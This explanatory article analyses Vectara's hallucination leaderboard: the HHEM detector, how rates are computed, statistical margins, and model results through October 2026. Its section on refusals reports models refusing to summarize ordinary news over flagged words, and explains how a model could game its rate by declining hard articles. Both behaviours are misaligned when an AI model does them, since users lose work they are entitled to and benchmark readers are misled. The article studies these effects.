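# Vectara's hallucination leaderboard: how often language models add unsupported content to summaries

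## How the leaderboard computes a hallucination rate

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard is a public table that ranks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by how often they add unsupported content when they summarize a document. Vectara sells software that answers questions from a company's own files. Simon Hughes, who built the leaderboard with colleagues including Minseok Bae and Miaoran Li, announced it on Vectara's blog on 6 November 2023, with results for eleven models. Hughes died that month. Vectara named the small model that scores the summaries the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) after him, as it explained in a post on Hugging Face (2024).

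On this leaderboard, a hallucination is content in a summary that the source document contradicts or does not support. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its scored summaries whose HHEM score falls below a fixed threshold.

### Why summaries

A summary comes with its source, so a tester can check it by comparing the two texts, without using outside information. When a chatbot answers a question from memory, an outside tester has no such reference text. The tester does not know what text the model was trained on, and a program able to judge any answer on any subject would need at least as much knowledge as the chatbot.

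In Vectara's launch post, *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Hughes also gave a practical reason for testing models on summaries. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and the model answers from them. This task is close to summarizing, so a model that keeps to its source in a summary should also keep to the search results in a RAG system.

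Vectara goes further on its project page, *Hallucination Leaderboard*, and calls the hallucination rate in summaries a good analogue of how truthful a model is overall. This is a much broader claim, because the leaderboard tests only how closely a model follows a text it is given. A model can do that well and still give a wrong date when it has no text to follow.

A summary's agreement with its source document, which researchers call factual consistency or faithfulness, is different from truth. Suppose a document reads, "The museum in Oslo reopened on Friday after two years of repairs," and the summary reads, "The museum in Oslo, Norway's capital, reopened on Friday." The added detail is true, but the summary counts as hallucinated because the document never mentions Norway or capitals. A summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source counts as consistent. Vectara's model card for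 HHEM gives the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. The open version of HHEM gives the summary "The capital of France is Paris" a score of 0.01, close to the lowest possible.

### From document to percentage

Vectara asks each model to summarize a set of documents, one at a time. Until October 2025 it used about 1,000 short texts, mostly news, and since November 2025 it has used 7,731 longer and more varied articles. On the original set, Vectara ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word each time and so removes most of the randomness from its output.

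The original prompt told the model to stick to the passage and asked for a concise summary of its core points. The stricter prompt that Vectara introduced with the 2025 set forbids inference and outside knowledge, caps the summary at 20 percent of the original's length, and supplies a fixed sentence for the model to return if it cannot summarize the text.

HHEM then takes in the document and the summary and outputs a number from 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (consistent). Vectara counts any summary below 0.5 as hallucinated. The rest is division:

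hallucination rate = 100 × (summaries scoring below 0.5) ÷ (summaries scored)

A model with 90 flagged summaries out of 900 has a hallucination rate of 10%. The table also lists the remainder, here 90%, as the factual consistency rate.

Each summary with unsupported content adds one to the count, however much of it is wrong. A harmless error counts the same as one that would matter a great deal in a medical file. Hughes gave two examples that would count equally. In the first, the source described the actor Mark Wahlberg as a fan of the boxer Manny Pacquiao, and a model's summary made Pacquiao the fan instead. In the second, the source was a single sentence identifying Veeru Devgan as an Indian stunt choreographer and film director. Google's PaLM-Chat expanded it into a paragraph that included two relatives, a career of more than 100 films and two directing credits, at least one of them wrong.

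The rate also treats reasonable guesses the same as wild inventions. One of the launch examples was a police report about plants in "an elaborate grow house". PaLM's summary called them cannabis plants, which most readers would also have assumed, and valued them at £100,000, a figure that couldn't be inferred from the text. The current prompt bans inference, so both additions break its rules.

### Refusals and summary length

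Some models decline to summarize some documents. In 2023, words about violence or pornography in news stories were enough to trigger several models' content filters. A refusal contains no unsupported detail, so counting it as a hallucination-free summary would reward models for refusing. Vectara leaves refusals out of the calculation, but it has described two ways of doing so.

For the original set, Vectara reported scoring only the documents that every model had summarized. The November 2023 version of the project page, *Hallucination Leaderboard*, lists 831 such documents out of 1,000. This is fair because every model is scored on the same texts, but when one model refuses to summarize a document, that document is removed for all the others, which can change the ranking. In the table dated 1 November 2023, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tied at 3.0% on the shared documents. Both had summarized all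 1,000, and on the full set Turbo's rate was about 0.3 percentage points higher.

For the 2025 set, Vectara computes each model's hallucination rate over only the articles that model summarized, so another model's refusal doesn't remove an article from the calculation. But a model can now lower its rate by declining difficult articles, so the table also shows its answer rate, the percentage of articles it summarized.

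Vectara's charts of the best models on the new set included only models with answer rates of at least 95%. This cutoff limits how much a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining difficult articles, but it doesn't eliminate the effect. For example, suppose a model would hallucinate on 10% of all articles, including half of the hardest 5%. If it declines that hardest 5%, its answer rate is 95% and its hallucination rate drops to 7.9%.

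For the original set, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) defines a refusal as any response of five words or fewer. The fixed sentence in the new prompt is seven words long, so that rule would not count it as a refusal, and the 2025 count presumably works differently.

The table also lists each model's average summary length in words, so readers can see when a model has written unusually little or unusually much. A short summary has fewer places to go wrong, and Vectara concedes that a program that only copied sentences from the source would have a perfect rate of 0%. The company says it measures consistency and leaves the quality of the summary to other tests. In the November 2023 table, on the original set, PaLM-Chat averaged 221 words and had the worst rate, 27.2%. Brevity does not guarantee a good rate, though. The plain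 PaLM model averaged 36 words and had a rate of 12.1%, while GPT-4 averaged 81 words and had a rate of 3.0%.

### HHEM and its versions

HHEM is a classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories. It takes a document, which the model card calls the premise, and a summary, which it calls the hypothesis. HHEM-2.1-Open, the current open version, places both in a template for judging whether the hypothesis is true given the premise. It then computes one value for "hallucinated" and one for "consistent", and the second value is the score. The score applies to the whole summary and does not show which sentence contains unsupported content.

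HHEM-2.1-Open's score depends on which text is the document and which is the summary. With "I am in California" as the document and "I am in United States" as the summary, the model returns 0.65, which passes. When the two are swapped, it returns 0.13, since a person in the United States could be in any state.

Vectara could have had people mark the summaries, but it wanted a test that it could repeat every time a new model appeared. It could also have used an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether the source supports the summary. In *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara objects that such judges are slow and that their verdicts can shift when the provider updates the model. It timed HHEM-2.1 at 0.6 seconds for a long text on a consumer graphics card, compared with up to 35 seconds for a judging method built on GPT-4. Using HHEM instead of these alternatives assumes that its verdicts track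 those of careful human readers, which has to be measured.

The detector has changed several times since 2023. In the table below, "open" means anyone can download and run the model; the commercial versions are available only through Vectara's platform. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process.

| Version | Date | Access | Languages | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
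| HHEM-1.0-Open | November 2023 | Open, 184 million parameters | English | 512 tokens |
| HHEM-2.0 | April 2024 | Commercial | English, French, German | No fixed limit |
| HHEM-2.1 | 2024 | Commercial | English, French, German | No fixed limit |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 2024 | Open, 110 million parameters | English | No fixed limit |
| HHEM-2.3 | 2025 | Commercial | Eleven | No fixed limit; better suited to long texts |

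The first version, HHEM-1.0, had a limit of 512 tokens, so it probably could not process the longest documents in full. Tamber and colleagues report that a quarter of the original documents had 424 words or more. At a rough conversion of four tokens to three words, 424 words is about 565 tokens before the summary is added.

Version 2.0 removed the cap and introduced a calibrated score. Vectara's *HHEM v2* explains that a score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance that the summary is consistent with its source. The published rate counts only summaries that score below 0.5, so it can differ from the share expected to contain a hallucination. If a hundred summaries each score 0.8, about twenty should contain a hallucination, but the published rate is 0% because all hundred score above 0.5.

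Vectara designed HHEM-2.1 to be more accurate and rebuilt the leaderboard on its scores. In Vectara's own example, a source passage described the plot of the film *Boyhood*, and the summary added the names of a director and two writers. HHEM-1.0-Open scored the pair at 0.98, almost perfectly consistent, while HHEM-2.1 scored it at 0.26. The change of detector alone meant that a summary that had counted in a model's favor now counted against it.

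Accounts differ on whether the leaderboard used the commercial or the open version of HHEM-2.1, and neither explains the discrepancy. On the project page of 12 August 2025, Vectara states that the rankings come from HHEM-2.1, its commercial model, and mentions HHEM-2.1-Open as a variant. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, write that the leaderboard relies on HHEM-2.1-Open. If it does, outsiders can check the results by downloading that model and rerunning it on the summaries that Vectara published for the original set.

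The latest version, HHEM-2.3, uses a base model with a much longer context window (the amount of text it can process well at once). Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, an undated comparison of the open and commercial models, names HHEM-2.3 as the leaderboard's detector. The August 2025 page still names HHEM-2.1, so the date of the switch is uncertain.

### How much of a gap is chance

A rate measured on a limited number of documents would come out a little differently on another batch of the same kind. For a rate p (written as a fraction) measured on n documents, the usual 95% margin of error is

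1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A hallucination rate of 1.5% on 831 documents means that about 12 summaries were flagged. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, more than half the rate itself. The formula for that margin is rough when so few summaries are flagged. An interval better suited to small counts runs from about 0.8% to 2.5%.

In the 12 August 2025 table for the original document set, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% and GPT-4, six rows lower, had 1.8%. On 831 documents, that gap is about three summaries (12 versus 15). If the two models had summarized separate batches of documents, the margin of error on the gap would be about 1.2 percentage points, four times the gap itself.

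GPT-4 and GPT-4o summarized the same documents, which can make a comparison more precise, but not enough here to show a real difference. The strongest evidence for one would be if GPT-4 failed on all 12 documents where GPT-4o failed and on three more. If the models were equally likely to fail, three disagreements would all point the same way one time in four, just as three coin tosses all land on the same side one time in four. The order of these two models in the table is therefore no evidence that either hallucinates less.

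The figure of 831 is doubtful for that table. Twelve flagged summaries out of 831 round to 1.4% and thirteen to 1.6%, so no count produces the published 1.5%. The page gave the same 831 in November 2023, when the table had twelve models, and in August 2025, when it had well over a hundred, so Vectara probably carried the number over. If the true base was all 1,000 documents, the margin at 1.5% is still just under 0.8 points.

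The 2025 set allows more reliable comparisons. At a rate of 10% on 7,731 articles, HHEM has flagged about 773 summaries, and the margin is about 0.7 points. That is hardly narrower than before in absolute terms, but it is now a fifteenth of the rate. Differences of several points between models are too large to be explained by chance. A difference of 0.3 points near 10% is still too small to rank two models from the table alone, because the margin on the gap between them is roughly 0.9 points if their errors are unrelated, and somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same articles. These margins cover only the chance involved in which documents were included. If HHEM misjudges a certain kind of summary, adding more articles will not correct the error.

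## Rates on the original articles, 2023 to 2025

The rates that Vectara published on its original documents are no longer current. They fall into two periods because the company switched detectors in 2024, from HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.1. Rates from the two detectors are not comparable, even for the same model on the same documents.

### The documents and the prompt

eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation (H2EM) Model Leaderboard*, a description from January 2024, puts the exact number of documents at 1,006. Most were brief. Tamber and colleagues give a median of about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer, which left a model with a sentence or two to summarize.

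Accounts conflict about where the documents came from. Vectara says on its project page that it took them primarily from the CNN/Daily Mail corpus, a collection of news stories that researchers often use to test summarizers. Tamber and colleagues list CNN, the Daily Mail, BBC News and Wikipedia as sources. They also cite the research behind several older test collections, including XSum, which consists of BBC articles, and FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Neither account includes the number of documents from each source.

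Some of the older collections overlap, which reduces the conflict a little. According to *QAFactEval* (2021), Polytope and SummEval, two of the collections Tamber and colleagues cite, use CNN/Daily Mail stories, and a third, FRANK, combines them with XSum. Still, the lengths of the leaderboard's documents suggest that they don't come "primarily" from CNN/Daily Mail. Those stories usually run to several hundred words, while half of the leaderboard's documents were no longer than about 217 words. The single sentence about Veeru Devgan in the launch post also reads like the start of an encyclopedia entry. The documents seem to be a mixture of news stories and short reference passages.

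The prompt began "You are a chat bot answering questions using data" and then gave the request for a concise summary as the question. It set no word limit, so average summary length varied widely, from 21 words for Google's Flan-T5-large to 202 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview in the table of 12 August 2025. Nearly every model received the same prompt. One exception was Apple's small OpenELM model, whose prompt had an extra line introducing the summary.

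### The first rates, November 2023

In the table of 1 November 2023, scored by HHEM-1.0, OpenAI's models had the lowest rates, at 3.0% for GPT-4 and 3.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta's three Llama 2 models followed at 5.1% to 5.9%. Cohere's two models had 7.5% and 8.5%, Anthropic's Claude 2 had 8.5%, and Mistral 7B had 9.4%. Google's two PaLM models had the highest rates.

Hughes noted in the launch post that some of the models that refused most often also hallucinated most. PaLM-Chat had summarized 88.8% of the documents and PaLM 92.4%, while every other model had summarized at least 98%. Hughes suggested that models better at recognizing harmless content might also be better at summarizing it correctly. Two models from one company were weak evidence for this, and the pattern did not last. In the August 2025 table, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max had the lowest answer rate, 88.8%, and a hallucination rate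 of 2.9%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 answered 89.5% and had a hallucination rate of 1.1%.

### The same summaries under a new detector

When Vectara moved the leaderboard to HHEM-2.1, the rates of models already on it changed, some drastically. The table below compares six models' rates on the leaderboard as of 1 November 2023 and 12 August 2025.

| Model | HHEM-1.0, November 2023 | HHEM-2.1, August 2025 | Average summary length in both tables |
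|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 81.1 words |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% | 84.1 words |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% | 84.9 words |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% | 82.1 words |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 119.9 words |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% | 87.5 words |

For all six models, the average length and the answer rate are identical to the decimal place in both tables. Vectara therefore almost certainly rescored the summaries it had collected in 2023, so GPT-4's rate fell from 3.0% to 1.8% and Claude 2's doubled because the scoring changed, not the summaries.

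Vectara may also have started counting every document a model had summarized, rather than only the 831 that all the models had summarized. That change alone is unlikely to explain Claude 2's result, because the model would have had to hallucinate on more than 60% of the added documents.

Why would one detector lower some rates and raise others? The published rate mixes real hallucinations with false alarms. If h is the true share of hallucinated summaries, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of consistent summaries that it wrongly flags, then

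published rate = h × r + (1 − h) × f

When a model rarely hallucinates, consistent summaries that the detector wrongly flags can make up most of its measured rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old detector catches 40% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 2.5% of consistent ones, while a new one catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%. Switching to the new detector would lower the measured rate from 2.9% to 1.8% for a model with a true rate of 1%, but raise it from 10.0% to 16.8% for a model with a true rate of 20%.

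Vectara describes HHEM-2.1 as better in both respects, which would produce this pattern. But a detector that had learned to favor the style of OpenAI's summaries could also produce it, so the pattern does not prove that the newer rates are more accurate.

The new detector also reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and the cheaper Claude 3 Sonnet. Vectara's *HHEM* (2024), a March update on Anthropic's Claude 3 models, ranked Opus slightly below Sonnet. Vectara warned readers not to make much of this because the set of documents was limited. In the August 2025 table, Opus had a hallucination rate of 10.1% and Sonnet 16.3%.

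For other models, the version changed along with the detector, so the two effects can't be separated. GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell from 3.0% to 1.7%, but Vectara first tested a preview from November 2023 and later tested the April 2024 release. Mistral 7B's rate was 9.4% for its first version and 9.5% for its third.

Google's Gemini Pro is harder to judge. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* gives its rate as 4.8%. That article is an undated republication of a Vectara article and still lists GPT-4 at its HHEM-1.0 rate of 3%. By August 2025, Gemini Pro's rate was 7.7%. Vectara used the general name "gemini-pro", which Google could reassign to a newer release, so a changed model may account for part of the rise.

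### Model families in August 2025

The table of 12 August 2025, one of the last to use the original set of articles, covers well over a hundred models, all scored by HHEM-2.1. Each column below lists models roughly from older to newer.

| GPT | Claude | Gemini | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo: 1.9% | Claude 2: 17.4% | Gemini Pro: 7.7% | Llama 2 70B: 5.9% | V2.5: 2.4% |
| GPT-4: 1.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 10.1% | 1.5 Pro: 9.1% | Llama 3 70B: 4.1% | V3: 3.9% |
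| GPT-4o: 1.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 4.6% | 2.0 Flash: 0.7% | Llama 3.1 405B: 3.9% | V3-0324: 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1: 2.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 4.4% | 2.5 Pro, March 2025: 1.1% | Llama 3.3 70B: 4.0% | V3.1: 5.5% |
| GPT-5 (high): 1.4% | Claude Opus 4.1: 4.2% | 2.5 Pro, June 2025: 2.6% | Llama 4 Maverick: 4.6% | |

Most of these rates come from a single test. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on hallucination benchmarks, gives the leaderboard's rates as of December 2024 for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight months later, all five rates were identical to the decimal. This suggests that Vectara neither retested the models nor replaced the source documents in those months, although *HalluLens* describes the documents as constantly updated. If a company updated a model without renaming it, the leaderboard would not have shown the difference.

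OpenAI's main GPT models had almost no room to improve. The rate fell by half a percentage point between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5, a difference that could be due to chance. It varied more with GPT-5's reasoning setting, from 1.4% at high to 4.9% at minimal.

Anthropic's models improved the most, from 17.4% for Claude 2 to 4.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but then stalled, with all the Claude models released in 2025 scoring between 4.2% and 4.8%. Their summaries averaged 98 to 116 words, compared with 78 for GPT-4o, which may have raised their rates. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 at its high setting averaged 96 words and had a lower rate.

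Google's rates rose and fell between releases. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini Pro, an updated version did better at about 6.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.7%, one of the lowest rates on the original set. The June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate of 2.6%. Meta's large models improved between Llama 2 and Llama 3, then stayed at around 4% to 5%.

The hallucination rate of DeepSeek's general-purpose models rose from 2.4% for V2.5 to 3.9% for V3 and 8.0% for the March 2025 update of V3, then fell to 5.5% for V3.1. The increase between the two V3 versions is about 41 summaries in a thousand, roughly twice the margin of error on the difference. DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, had a higher rate of 14.3%. Vectara accessed V2.5 and both V3 versions under the same name, "deepseek-chat", so the version labels depend on when it ran each test.

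### Does a larger model hallucinate less?

Models from different companies differ in training as well as size, so comparing models within a family is a fairer test of the effect of size. The rates below come from the same table of 12 August 2025. Sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Family | Hallucination rate by size |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: 11.3%; 13B: 10.5%; 70B: 5.9% |
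| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 20.7%; 3B: 7.9%; 8B: 5.4%; 70B: 5.0%; 405B: 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 25.2%; 1.5B: 15.8%; 3B: 7.0%; 7B: 2.8%; 14B: 4.2%; 32B: 3.0%; 72B: 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 3.7%; 1.7B: 4.4%; 4B: 2.7%; 8B: 3.0%; 14B: 2.2%; 32B: 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 5.3%; 4B: 3.7%; 12B: 2.8%; 27B: 3.0% |

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the hallucination rate falls sharply as models grow to 7 billion parameters, then stops falling. The 72B model's rate is 1.5 points higher than the 7B model's, a gap about as large as chance could produce. The newer Llama models follow a similar pattern, with most of the improvement below 8 billion parameters.

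Very small models can have low hallucination rates. Qwen3-0.6B had a rate of 3.7%, compared with 25.2% for the similarly sized model from the previous generation. Its rate was about the same as that of Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than 600 times larger. Alibaba changed something between the two generations that mattered far more for this task than size did. Vectara ran the Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so reasoning does not explain the improvement.

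The large benefit from size that Llama 2 shows between 13B and 70B seems to depend on which version of HHEM scored the summaries. In November 2023, HHEM-1.0 scored what appear to be the same summaries at 5.6% for the 7B model, 5.9% for 13B and 5.1% for 70B, so the Llama 2 results on the leaderboard that year showed no clear benefit from size.

The article that Intel republished made a stronger claim for small models. Intel's Neural Chat 7B then led the leaderboard at 2.8%, ahead of GPT-4 at 3%, although the article estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters. That difference, two summaries in a thousand, is within chance. So is GPT-4's lead under HHEM-2.1, 1.8% to 2.6%. Mistral 7B is a more informative comparison because Intel built Neural Chat from it. In August 2025, Mistral's own third version of the model had a rate of 9.5%, about 7 points above Neural Chat's 2.6%. The two models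 have the same size and origin, so the difference is probably due to their later training.

A separate experiment in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) supports the finding about the smallest models. It used HHEM to score summaries from several models, and Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B were among those with more hallucinated content. The figures were far from Vectara's, however. For Llama 3.1 8B, 72% of summaries scored above 0.5, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of about 28%, compared with 5.4% on the leaderboard.

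### Crowding at the top

By 12 August 2025, 27 models had rates of 2.0% or lower, including 22 between 1% and 2%. Rates in this group ranged from 0.6% for Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, a difference of about 14 summaries in a thousand. Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth at 0.9%, as measured by Vectara's detector.

A buyer could learn very little from the order within this group. GLM-4-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, ranked just above GPT-5. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then more than two years old, was only half a percentage point behind GPT-5 and well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. False alarms matter most when rates are this low. If HHEM-2.1 wrongly flagged 1% of consistent summaries, those errors would account for most of a published rate of 1.5%, and a better model could hardly score lower.

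In November 2025, Vectara gave this clustering as a reason for retiring the original documents, because it was making the best models harder to tell apart on the leaderboard.

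## The harder article set of November 2025 and the rates since

Ahmed Awadallah and Ofer Mendelevitch announced the replacement articles on Vectara's blog in November 2025. They cited the close scores at the top of the old leaderboard and changes in the models, which could now read much longer texts and often reasoned step by step before answering. The original short documents could not test how a model handles a long report. Vectara reran many models from the old leaderboard on the new articles and dropped those it believed few people still used.

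### The articles and the prompt

The 2025 set has 7,731 articles, 3,792 of low complexity and 3,939 of high complexity. They range from about 50 words to 24,000 (roughly 32,000 tokens) and cover ten subjects: technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. Vectara's example of low complexity is a first-person news article about panic attacks. Its example of high complexity is a passage from a processor manual that explains how the settings of certain input pins determine the order in which the device tries its start-up modes. Vectara gives no rule for telling the two apart.

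Vectara keeps the articles private so that AI companies can't tune their models to them. As a result, outsiders can't compare a summary with its source, which they could do with the original set.

The new prompt limits a summary to 20 percent of the article's length, which is tight for short texts. On the original set, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 78 words, more than a third of the length of the median document (about 217 words). Under the new rule, the summary of an article that long can be at most 43 words, and the summary of a 50-word article at most ten. The limit for the longest articles is 4,800 words, though a model that follows the instruction to be concise will probably write far fewer. The prompt also bans introductory remarks and requires the model to keep the tone of the passage.

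### Longer and more complex articles

Vectara found consistently higher hallucination rates on the high-complexity articles than on the low-complexity ones. When it sorted the articles into ten groups by length, rates generally rose with length. Rates also differed by subject, and the pattern was similar across models.

Longer articles could raise the hallucination rate even if models are just as accurate on each statement, because a summary with more statements has more chances to include an unsupported one. Suppose each statement has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary with 5 statements would then contain a hallucination 4.9% of the time, and one with 20 statements 18.2% of the time. The increase Vectara found could therefore mean that models make more errors per statement when summarizing long articles, or only that they write longer summaries.

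HHEM's own errors may contribute too. To pass a correct summary of a 20,000-word report, the detector has to find the text in the report that supports it. If it misses the relevant sentence, it flags the summary even though it is correct.

Length, complexity and subject probably overlap, since legal documents and technical manuals tend to be both long and difficult. Vectara charted each separately, so its results don't show how much each one adds to the hallucination rate.

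### Rates from launch to October 2026

At launch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, among models that answered at least 95% of the time. The rates for Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 were not much higher. Several of the best-known models did much worse. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b were all above 10%.

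The rates below come from Vectara's table of 22 October 2026, on the 2025 set. Each column runs roughly from older to newer models.

| GPT | Claude | Gemini | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: 5.6% | Opus 4.5: 10.9% | 2.5 Pro: 7.0% | Llama 3.3 70B: 4.1% | V3: 6.1% |
| GPT-5 (high): 15.1% | Opus 4.7: 12.0% | 3 Pro: 13.6% | Llama 4 Maverick: 8.2% | R1: 11.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (high): 10.8% | Opus 5.5: 9.9% | 4 Argon: 12.1% | | V4 Pro: 8.6% |
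| GPT-5.4: 7.0% | | | | V4.1 Flash: 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.4% | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra: 8.7% | | | | |

No model family improves steadily. GPT-4.1 is the oldest GPT model listed but has the lowest rate of them, and the rates of OpenAI's later models rise and fall by several points. Gemini 4 Argon has a lower rate than Gemini 3 Pro but a higher one than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates of Anthropic's Opus models are within about two points of each other. The drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 is about twice the margin of error, but the one-point difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 is close to that margin.

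The new set does spread the leading models out: those in this table range from 4.1% to 15.1%.

Cheaper models often have lower hallucination rates than more capable models from the same developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate at launch was 3.3%, about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash had about half the rate of V4 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, was listed at 9.8% by CodingFleet, a website that copied the leaderboard's rates in May 2026. That is about a point below Opus 4.5's rate in the October table. On these figures, a company that only needs faithful summaries would have little reason to pay for the largest model.

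The October table omits two of the current flagships, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, because they came out in November 2026. In May 2026, CodingFleet listed Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then new, among the models that did not yet have a score on the new set.

GPT-5 (high) reportedly had a rate of 19.2% before the leaderboard listed it at 15.1%. In its launch post, Vectara said only that GPT-5's rate was above 10%, which fits either figure. If the earlier rate was correct, the difference is about 317 summaries, far more than chance would explain. A new detector is unlikely to have caused the drop, because it would probably have changed Gemini 3 Pro's rate too, and that was 13.6% in both November 2025 and October 2026. Vectara may instead have collected new summaries from GPT-5 or corrected a mistake in the first run.

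### The same models on both sets

Eight models, or close versions of them, have rates on both sets. The figures for the original set come from Vectara's table of 12 August 2025, and the figures for the 2025 set come from the October 2026 table, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose rate dates from the launch in November 2025.

| Model | Original set | 2025 set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1.4% | 15.1% |
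| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 preview on the original set) | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 11.3% |

GPT-5 (high) has the lowest rate of the eight models on the old set and the highest on the new one. Its rate is nearly eleven times as high on the new set, while Llama 3.3 70B's is almost unchanged. No single factor can convert old rates into new ones, because the ratio between them is different for every model.

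DeepSeek-R1's apparent improvement may be due to an ambiguous label. The August 2025 table also listed a later version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, at 7.7%. If Vectara ran that version on the new articles, its rate rose from 7.7% to 11.3%. The label "DeepSeek-V3" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to any of three versions.

Vectara changed the articles and the prompt together, and probably switched the detector from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3 at about the same time. A new detector alone can change a model's rate a lot, as it did for Claude 2 in 2024. To measure each effect, Vectara would have to rerun some models while changing one thing at a time, for example with the old prompt and the new articles.

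A chart that joined the two sets would therefore be misleading. It would show GPT-5 (high) hallucinating nearly eleven times as often after November 2025, even if OpenAI had not changed the model.

### Does reasoning raise the rate?

Many of the models with high rates on the 2025 set are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which don't, have lower rates than most of them. But these models also differ in age, size and training, so comparing closely related models, or one model at two reasoning settings, is a better test of whether reasoning raises the rate.

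The first seven rows below use the original article set and the table of 12 August 2025. The last row uses the 2025 set and the table of October 2026.

| Comparison, from less to more reasoning | Hallucination rate | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% to 14.3% | 88 to 77 words |
| Qwen2.5-32B to QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% to 16.1% | 68 to 202 words |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 1.5% to 2.4% | 78 to 73 words |
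| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Flash Thinking (experimental versions) | 1.3% to 1.8% | 60 to 73 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off to on | 4.4% to 4.5% | 98 to 100 words |
| o4-mini, low to high | 6.8% to 5.1% | 82 to 79 words |
| GPT-5, minimal to high | 4.9% to 1.4% | 84 to 96 words |
| GPT-5.2, low to high | 8.4% to 10.8% | Not available |

Only four of these differences are clearly larger than chance would explain. The reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba did much worse than their non-reasoning counterparts, and GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse at its high setting. GPT-5 did better at its high setting than at minimal. Turning on thinking made no measurable difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

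Summary length explains only part of QwQ-32B-Preview's higher hallucination rate. Its summaries had about three times as many words as Qwen2.5-32B's. If errors were equally likely in every stretch of text, that would raise Qwen2.5-32B's rate of 3.0% to about 9%, well below QwQ's 16.1%. Length doesn't explain the other large differences for which lengths are known, because the longer summaries had fewer hallucinations. V3's summaries were longer than R1's, and GPT-5's were longer at the high setting.

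#### What DeepSeek-R1 added

Vectara studied DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models in two blog posts. In one, *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Forrest Bao, Chenyu Xu and Mendelevitch scored the summaries with HHEM-2.1 and with pairs of LLM judges, following Google's FACTS method. HHEM gave a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. The three pairs of judges gave rates of 3.1% to 4.4% for R1 and 2.0% to 3.0% for V3. Every pair rated R1 higher, but by only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, which is within the usual margin of error for about 1,000 documents.

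For OpenAI's models, the judges gave o1 a slightly lower hallucination rate than GPT-4o, the reverse of HHEM's order. Those differences were also small enough to be due to chance, and Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning made models less faithful.

In the same post, Vectara suggested that R1 wrote many borderline summaries, because its HHEM scores varied about four times as much as V3's. One of the figures behind this comparison must be wrong or come from different data. Vectara reported a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06 for V3's scores. With those values, at most about 2.4% of the scores could fall below 0.5, even allowing for rounding, but V3's published hallucination rate was 3.9%.

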